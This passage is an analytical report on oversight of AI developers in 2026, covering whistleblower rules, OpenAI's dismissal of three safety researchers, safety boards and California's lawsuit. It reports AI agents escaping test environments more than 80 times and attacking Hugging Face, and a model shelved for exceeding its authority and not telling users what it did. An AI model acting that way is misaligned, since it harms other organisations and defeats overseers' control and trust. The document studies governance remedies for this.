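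Anthropic also had to release former employees from promises not to criticise it. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some severance agreements had contained them. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy published later that year, Anthropic promised not to use such terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. It also promised an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy, with a route to the board for reports about the executive in charge of the policy.

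Outsiders can learn more about reporting in general from OpenAI's published policy than from Anthropic's. But Anthropic's channel is better suited to dangerous conduct that is legal, because an employee can report a broken safety commitment without finding a law that the company has violated. This protection weakens if the company weakens its commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, and its staff could no longer report a failure to pause as a breach.

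### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals.

During the summer, Balesni and others had argued that developers should agree not to build models whose reasoning humans could no longer read. Korbak was helping METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, and said he had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Both men were in contact with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. Greenblatt had drafted a similar proposal on readable reasoning, and METR had contracted him to help analyse the agents' logs.

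On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers, among others, to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had been sending disappearing messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

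OpenAI says it fired three safety researchers after finding a pattern of misconduct. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had described in public. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason it dismissed them.

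The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had first removed company secrets from it. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

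Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, which she could still reach because the company had not removed her access when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem but, according to the Journal, did not explain what the problem was.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack, which is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard. OpenAI may have had other evidence that it chose not to reveal, Korbak's manager may have described the reasons badly, or the rules may have been a pretext. The public record does not show which explanation is right.

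OpenAI did have some reason to worry about theft. Authorities had arrested a man weeks earlier for allegedly bugging discussions in one of the company's meeting rooms, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The article also describes an earlier dispute that gives outsiders reason for suspicion. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and he has claimed that OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board.

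### Whistleblowing or authorised contact?

Much of what the three did was not whistleblowing in the usual sense, although the House Democrats called them "apparent whistleblowers". By the researchers' own account, Korbak was doing his job when he spoke to METR, and Balesni had permission to discuss a policy proposal. Neither claims to have secretly given an outsider evidence of wrongdoing. Even if OpenAI is right that they mishandled secrets, that alone would not make them whistleblowers.

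Their warnings inside the company come closer to whistleblowing. Balesni discussed the loss of readable reasoning with a board member and a senior executive, and Korbak believes he lost his job for raising the same concern. If OpenAI dismissed them for this, it punished the kind of internal report that hotlines are meant to encourage.

SB 53 might protect such warnings, since all three worked on safety. They would have to show that they were covered employees, that the warnings contributed to their dismissal, and that they had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The last is difficult to show when the danger is that future models will become harder to monitor. If they did, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court could examine the messages and policies in private, so OpenAI could prove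 its case without publishing its secrets.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the rules on contact with evaluators were so unclear that both sides could claim to have followed them. In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the researchers asked for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines are now". In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi calls good rules of this kind an early test of the company. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but thezvi points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it.

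The agreement with Apollo Research that OpenAI announced in November sets clearer rules, mostly by restricting contact to approved staff. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, employees may share information as they would with a colleague, apart from listed exceptions. Both are clearer than leaving staff to guess, but only Anthropic's makes openness the default. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Although he is not a neutral witness, an employee who had read about the phone searches could reasonably have the same fear without hearing about it from him.

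### Protecting disclosures without exposing model secrets

Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping their designs secret, and a badly worded whistleblower law could make theft easier. Someone who sells a model's architecture to a competitor should not escape punishment by calling the sale a safety warning. But people can often report a danger without revealing the design behind it. For example, an employee could tell a regulator that the company claims it can read a model's reasoning, but its own tests show that it usually can't. The regulator would then know what to investigate, and the report would not help anyone build the model.

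The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Like many whistleblower laws, it doesn't clearly cover dangers that are legal. Congress could close this gap by extending the protection to the "substantial and specific" dangers in Grassley's bill, while still requiring employees to tell only officials or a lawyer.

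An employee could also help investigators without taking any documents. She could tell a regulator where the company keeps a test report and give the file's SHA-256 hash. The regulator could then demand the report from the company and use the hash to check that it was the version she had seen. A mismatch would be weaker evidence, because even saving the file in another format would change the hash. This works only if the regulator has the legal power to demand the file and the employee was allowed to open it.

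Intelligence agencies have a similar problem, because their staff cannot legally give classified evidence to the public. Under a 1998 US law, intelligence employees can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence did not forward by that deadline a complaint about President Trump that the inspector general had found credible and urgent. An AI version of this law should therefore let the inspector send credible reports straight to Congress or a regulator without anyone's approval.

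Lawmakers could also protect employees who report concerns to outside evaluators, provided that the evaluators have signed confidentiality agreements. An employee at Anthropic could then rely on the law as well as the company's promise. But that promise has exceptions, including model architecture, and the OpenAI researchers were worried about an architecture that might hide a model's reasoning. If companies keep details of architecture from evaluators, their staff will need to report to a government official who is allowed to see the design and knows enough to understand it.

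## Independent safety boards and what they can stop

An auditor's finding or an engineer's warning changes little unless it reaches someone who can stop the work. At an AI company, that person is usually an executive, who may also have promised customers a release date. An independent safety board oversees safety decisions separately from management, either as a committee of the company's board or as an outside body. Some safety boards can halt a release, while others can only give advice.

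Five questions help to decide whether a board is independent in fact:

1. Who appoints and removes its members? A chief executive who can replace a critic seldom needs to overrule one.
2. What can it learn without management's help? Directors who see only the slides that executives prepare will miss whatever the executives leave out.
3. Can it stop a release or a training run? OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so a power over releases alone would have come too late.
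4. Who pays its staff? Part-time directors can't read thousands of logs themselves.
5. To whom do its members owe duties? A director who must protect shareholders' money will weigh a delay differently from one who must protect the public.

The table applies these questions to three existing bodies and to the committees that companies promised in the White House Accord. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of directors of the nonprofit that controls the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of outsiders who elect some of the company's directors. Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Neither the accord nor Mascellino's report on its signing names any company's committee.

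| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust | Meta's Oversight Board | Committees under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | The nonprofit's board, which includes Altman | Existing trustees choose their successors | Trustees whom Meta appointed, with the board proposing candidates | Not specified |
| What it can learn | Its chair may attend company board meetings and receives directors' papers | Advance notice of major changes to the company | Meta's answers to its questions | Reports from control teams and from internal and external checkers |
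| Can it stop a release or training run? | A release, yes; a training run, unclear | Only through the directors it elects | No | No express power |
| Who pays its staff | The company must supply staff free of charge | Unclear | A separate trust that Meta funds | Not specified |
| Duty | To the nonprofit's mission | To the trust's public-benefit purpose | To the board's charter | Ordinary duties of directors, which vary by company |
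| Known to have stopped anything? | Formally requested two delays | Nothing known | Has reversed decisions about posts | Nothing known |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Altman belonged to this committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent under Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left, and the other members, according to The Decoder, were Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel.

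The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have challenged the change, agreed not to object in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the committee in the nonprofit and requires a contract that gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Both states' terms let the committee require safeguards, up to halting a release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) specifies that it may do so even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

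Kolter may not sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. On safety matters, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

The terms mention halting releases but not training runs. The approval right might cover training too, because the committee oversees how OpenAI develops models, but OpenAI has not published the contract. Kolter's right to information also depends on what executives tell the company's board. If they never pass on an engineer's warning, it will be missing from his papers too. OpenAI has said that its review of the Hugging Face attack took place "with oversight from" the committee, but it has not said whether the committee knew about the warnings of May and June.

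Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by two advocacy groups that have campaigned for stronger nonprofit control, found other weaknesses. In early September, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The review found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants.

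The agreement with California offers a remedy for the lack of staff. The company must provide the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. If the committee still has no staff, the nonprofit's directors have either not asked for any or not insisted. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may not see the need. He testified this year that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

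On 9 September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He once led alignment research at OpenAI, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, and founded the research centre where METR began as a project. This background gives him unusual expertise, but his link to METR makes OpenAI's overseer less separate from one of its evaluators. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The agreements required the nonprofit to have a second director who serves only on its board by late October. Christiano meets that requirement unless he has also joined the company's board, and in his statement he mentions only the nonprofit's.

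Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the committee could request delays, but he declined to say whether it ever had, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026 he answered under oath as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back.

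This is the best public evidence that a safety board at a frontier developer has delayed anything. It doesn't show which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. It also doesn't show what would have happened if management had refused. The public learned of the delays only because of a lawsuit. OpenAI could publish the number of requests each year, and how management responded, without revealing anything about its models.

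### Who paused Astra?

OpenAI slowed or stopped work several times in 2026, but its public statements do not credit the committee with any of these decisions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the large run had restarted on 28 August and that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Both posts use "we" throughout and name no board body. Altman explained the August pause to a journalist, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

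In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI also said it would resume training only after improving its containment and introducing live monitoring (Mother Jones, *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump*, 2026). Neither article mentions the committee. The committee may have approved or even demanded these decisions in private, but outsiders have no evidence that it did.

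OpenAI's written procedure suggests that management normally decides. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. The framework dates from April 2025, so it does not mention the powers that the attorneys general secured that October. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the advisory group. The index also says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of executives.

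Who does the underlying risk assessment is also disputed. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Management has to make some stops itself. Under the August monitoring rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Part-time directors could not react that fast. They are better placed to decide when work may restart, because that decision can wait for evidence and commercial pressure is strongest then. OpenAI took weeks to restart its largest run, so the committee would have had time to approve the decision and publish its reasons.

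Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of good intentions than a promise, because OpenAI had to give something up. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic and that the news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference. But Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argues that no private company should make it. If management can make such decisions alone, it can also release the next model without anyone else's approval.

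### Anthropic's trust and Meta's Oversight Board

Anthropic's trust holds a special class of shares that carries no right to profits but lets it elect a growing number of directors. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and Anthropic said directors chosen by the trust now formed a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors after consulting the company.

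The trust cannot stop a release itself. The directors it chooses could, if they voted together, but they owe the same duties as the rest of the board and need not follow the trustees' wishes. If they approved a release that the trustees considered reckless, the trustees' main remedy would be to choose other directors.

Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. Anthropic described this power as a failsafe for an experimental structure when it introduced the trust in 2023. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless, because outsiders did not know how easily shareholders could overrule it. Nobody has reported that the trust has halted anything. It is unclear whether the trustees objected in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause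 development. The policy that contained the pledge required the board to consult the trustees about changes but gave them no veto.

Meta's Oversight Board has no authority over Meta's AI models, but it has more experience than the others in ruling against the company that created it. Meta must follow the board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but the board's advice on wider policy is not binding. In 2019, Meta put $130 million into a separate trust to fund the board, and it later added $150 million. Managers therefore cannot cut the board's budget in response to an unwelcome ruling, though the trust will eventually need more money.

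The board had secure funding but could not count on getting reliable information from Facebook. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal, using documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen, revealed how a system called cross-check shielded prominent users from Facebook's normal rules. The board then said that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" about the system, even though the board had asked about it. An AI safety board that relied on a developer's answers could be misled in the same way and might also learn of it through the press.

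### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Few company boards have had more formal power over a chief executive than OpenAI's had in 2023. The nonprofit's directors controlled the business, investors had no vote, and most of the directors held no shares. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were D'Angelo, the safety researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

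Toner said in a 2024 podcast that directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that Altman had told the board an internal safety panel had approved three new GPT-4 features. When Toner asked for the documents, she found that the panel had approved only one.

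Altman's supporters dispute that this justified dismissing him. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded that the previous directors had acted within their authority but that his conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

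The dispute came up again in the Musk trial. Courthouse News reported that Toner testified that OpenAI's original mission was "deeply related" to safety. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that former directors had criticised Altman's honesty. According to Piedmont Exedra, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman and an expert on nonprofits both gave testimony suggesting that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman and that Musk said he would appeal. The jury ruled on Musk's claims and did not decide whether the directors had been right in 2023.

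Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also stood to lose money, because investors had been about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The directors gave no detailed reasons for the dismissal, so staff had little reason to accept these losses. Sutskever changed sides, Altman returned, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

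The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they had relied on him for much of their information and had not prepared staff or investors for their decision. Kolter's access to the company's meetings and papers only partly solves the first problem, because Altman and his colleagues still influence what goes into them.

### Advisory boards at Google and Axon

Google announced an AI ethics council of eight outsiders on 26 March 2019 and abolished it nine days later. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member had already resigned. Google had chosen the members itself, planned only four meetings that year, and given the council no power over any product. Because the council had produced no work, the dispute was entirely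 about its membership, and Google could end it by closing the council.

The AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police cameras, had more influence. In 2019 Axon followed the board's advice not to put facial recognition on body cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the 12 board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

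Public resignations may therefore stop a project even if a board has no veto. But members can resign only once, and Axon lost the people most willing to object to its next idea. Axon's board failed because the chief executive could ignore a vote he had lost, and recruiting better experts would not have fixed that.

### Directors' duty to watch for critical risks

Ordinary company directors also have a legal duty to oversee serious risks, whether or not the company has a safety board. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, lawyers call it the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a health care company. Shareholders usually enforce it by suing directors on the company's behalf. They have two main ways to show a breach:

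- The directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board.
- The directors had such a system but knowingly ignored its warnings.

The shareholders have to show bad faith, not just bad judgement or carelessness, and most of these suits fail. In 2019, however, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, yet the board had no committee or regular procedure for monitoring it.

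The Boeing ruling of September 2021 applied this reasoning to a much larger company. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss it and had no way of hearing employees' safety complaints. They also alleged that directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge, Morgan Zurn, ruled that these allegations, if true, would support both kinds of claim. The directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing rather than to the victims' families.

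A frontier developer's board would find it hard to argue that controlling its models is a side issue. A safety committee that actually receives reports helps directors answer a claim that they had no system for learning about safety problems. A claim that they ignored warnings would depend on what they knew. If OpenAI's directors had heard about the June alert and knowingly done nothing, shareholders would have a stronger case than if nobody had told them. Ignorance is not a complete defence, though, since part of the complaint against Boeing's directors was that they had never arranged to be told.

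These cases have mostly concerned companies that broke the law. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a suit against directors of the software company SolarWinds over a huge cyberattack by outsiders, partly because the shareholders had not connected the directors' conduct to any lawbreaking by the company. An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems may raise the question of whether the AI company broke the law, but a dangerous training run that harms nobody may not. Safety laws such as California's SB 53 make such suits easier to bring because they create more legal obligations for directors to oversee.

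Public-benefit status leaves the Caremark duty in place but changes how directors may weigh profit. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose. This protects directors who delay a profitable model for the public's sake, but it does little to make unwilling directors do so, because members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance. Only shareholders can sue, and they generally must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth if that is less.

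OpenAI's terms are stricter because its directors may not balance the mission against profit at all when deciding on safety. The nonprofit's directors also answer to the attorneys general, who can act for the public without owning shares. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the Hugging Face attack, names both the nonprofit and the company as defendants.

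### Can a powerful board survive?

After November 2023, many people concluded that a board could not really control an AI company whose staff and investors were free to leave. Suppose that blocking a release would prevent harm worth H, but that with probability x the staff would move to a competitor and release much the same model there. Blocking it also costs the organisation K in lost people and money. The board gains by acting only if

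(1 − x)H > K

If H is 100, K is 20 and x is 0.9, blocking the release prevents an expected harm of only 10 but causes a loss of 20, so a sensible board would allow it. Managers who know this can ignore the board's objections, which makes its formal power worthless even if no one takes it away. The board may even do harm if its existence reassures outsiders.

But x and K depend on what the board does. Employees are less likely to resign over a month's delay than over the sudden dismissal of a popular chief executive, which may be why Kolter's committee met no resistance. A board can also lower x by explaining its decisions. In 2023 staff had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. OpenAI gave specific reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and no mass departure followed. But management made that announcement, so it doesn't show that staff would accept the same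 decision from a board that had overruled management.

Investors who stay can pressure a board by asking for weaker controls in return for new money. Anthropic's shareholders already have a lawful way to change its trust. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm that the nonprofit's control and the committee's contractual rights will survive the sale. California must receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, so OpenAI could not quietly weaken that authority in a deal with investors.

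Law could reduce x further than any company's own rules. In 2023, Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff a place to continue the same work partly because no regulator would have stopped them. If every developer needed outside approval to release a dangerous model, staff could not avoid the requirement by moving to a competitor, and a board that blocked a release would not be handing the business to a less careful company.

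## Oversight imposed by courts and regulators

A board that blocks a release can lose the support of staff and investors, but a court's authority over a company doesn't depend on their support. METR saw a wider set of data on the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI agreed to provide it. A state attorney general can demand the same data and, if the company refuses, ask a judge to enforce the demand.

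### What the law can compel

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. In California, the attorney general can issue one during an investigation, before suing anyone. The company may object that the demand is too broad or covers confidential legal advice, and the two sides often negotiate for weeks or months. If they can't agree, a judge decides. A company that disobeys the judge is in contempt of court and may have to pay fines until it complies.

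Lying also carries greater penalties when a court or regulator compels the answer. When METR sent Anthropic its checklist in 2025, METR had to rely largely on the company's good faith. A witness who lies under oath commits perjury, and knowingly lying to a US federal agency is a crime even without an oath. Individuals can be prosecuted for these crimes, and they may be less willing than their employer to take that risk. Sworn testimony can also reveal facts that a company keeps confidential, as it did with the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee had requested.

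A court can also issue an injunction, which orders a company to do something or stop doing it. A company under an injunction has to ask the judge to change the order's terms, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy on its own. If the company breaks the order, the judge can tighten or extend it.

These powers have drawbacks. A company that expects a lawsuit will send every answer through its lawyers and say no more than it must. Investigators usually keep what they receive confidential unless they sue, so the public may learn nothing for years. Investigators may also know too little about AI to ask the right questions.

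### California's case against OpenAI

In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and on 30 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and invites anyone with information to contact the office. SB 53 protects some AI employees who do so.

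On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its company in San Francisco Superior Court. No court has tested his allegations. He makes them "on information and belief", a legal phrase for facts that the state believes but may not yet be able to prove.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the suit's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which is harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

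According to the complaint, OpenAI told the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in environments strong enough to keep them from breaking out. The state says OpenAI violated its own policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

"Constant oversight" could mean several things. Groups such as METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI could argue that this counts as oversight. The state may find a written commitment easier to use than that phrase. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports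 an allegation that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. A court could check this allegation by comparing the framework with OpenAI's records.

To prove a fraudulent practice under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI meant it to. The state could therefore win this claim by establishing a misstatement without establishing concealment. The complaint says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped before the Hugging Face attack, which leaves open whether OpenAI noticed those signs.

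The complaint also says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. That doesn't quite match OpenAI's published chronology, in which the company itself linked the attack to its own agents. Sworn testimony from the staff who handled the May and June alerts could settle this discrepancy and also show who understood the warnings and when.

### More than 80 losses of control

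In its complaint, the state says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's press release, which The Vanguard USA quotes, calls the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". The two descriptions may not mean the same thing, because an agent can escape a test environment without attacking anyone. IBTimes UK stresses that the cases are self-reported and are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

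NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the number is higher than OpenAI had publicly disclosed or outside researchers had found. Outsiders cannot yet match it to the incidents OpenAI has published or to the more than 100 organisations it has warned, because an incident can affect several organisations or none. Still, the public now knows of a total that OpenAI's own disclosure framework had not produced.

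The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to detail all the incidents it knows about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. When the subpoena arrived, OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The state also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, NPR reports.

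If the state had asked for a full list of incidents and OpenAI knowingly withheld it, that would fit the strict meaning of concealment better than most of the cases disclosed since July. But the lawsuit came only 47 days after the subpoena, and large companies often take longer than that to deliver documents, which they hand over in stages. OpenAI may also have had legal objections to some requests. A judge would need to see the subpoenas, the answers and any objections to decide whether OpenAI was stalling.

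Bonta's lawsuit gave him another way to obtain the evidence, because each side in a civil case can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from the other. OpenAI can first ask the judge to dismiss claims that would fail even if the alleged facts were true, and it can ask to keep trade secrets sealed.

### What the state wants, and what OpenAI says

California asks the court for injunctions, an end to the alleged nuisance, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. How strongly the penalties deter depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents and penalised both defendants for each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million people who received it, the total would be $5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals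 court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, based on a count of individual misleading communications.

The nuisance claim may be harder to win. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI could reply that most incidents did little damage and that it has since fixed the problem. California courts have accepted ambitious nuisance claims before, including one that former makers of lead paint settled for $305 million in 2019. In that case, however, the courts had found that the companies promoted a product they knew was poisonous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioid painkillers, partly because it thought judges should not use nuisance law to regulate products.

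OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created its disclosure framework. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also said OpenAI would keep engaging constructively with Bonta's office. His statement did not address the complaint about the subpoenas.

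OpenAI's objection that the state is singling it out has some merit. Anthropic, Google and Meta had incidents too, and the suit draws partly on what OpenAI chose to disclose. Other developers may conclude that a company that publishes less is harder to sue. A legal duty to report would weaken the incentive to withhold information, because staying silent would itself be a violation.

Bonta isn't a neutral judge of the dispute either. He is an elected official, and suing an unpopular company may help him politically. But the state's finances give him a reason not to sue. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

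By late November the case had produced no ruling. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports only that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November. Other states are also looking into the attack. Iowa's attorney general leads a group of 15 seeking information from OpenAI, according to Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

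### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating the industry more widely. A senior official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the FTC sent civil subpoenas to both companies on 14 October. According to the one unnamed source in *Scoop*, each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The source also said the FTC would later send demands to outside AI organisations and planned to make senior executives testify.

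FTC staff can request both a company's incident records and its marketing, then compare what it knew with what it told customers. The FTC can act against a claim that would mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them, even if the company didn't intend to deceive. It has less reason to act if the company never advertised the safeguard that failed.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It obtains an order, often through a settlement, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each breach of that order. A company not already under such an order may therefore lose little money.

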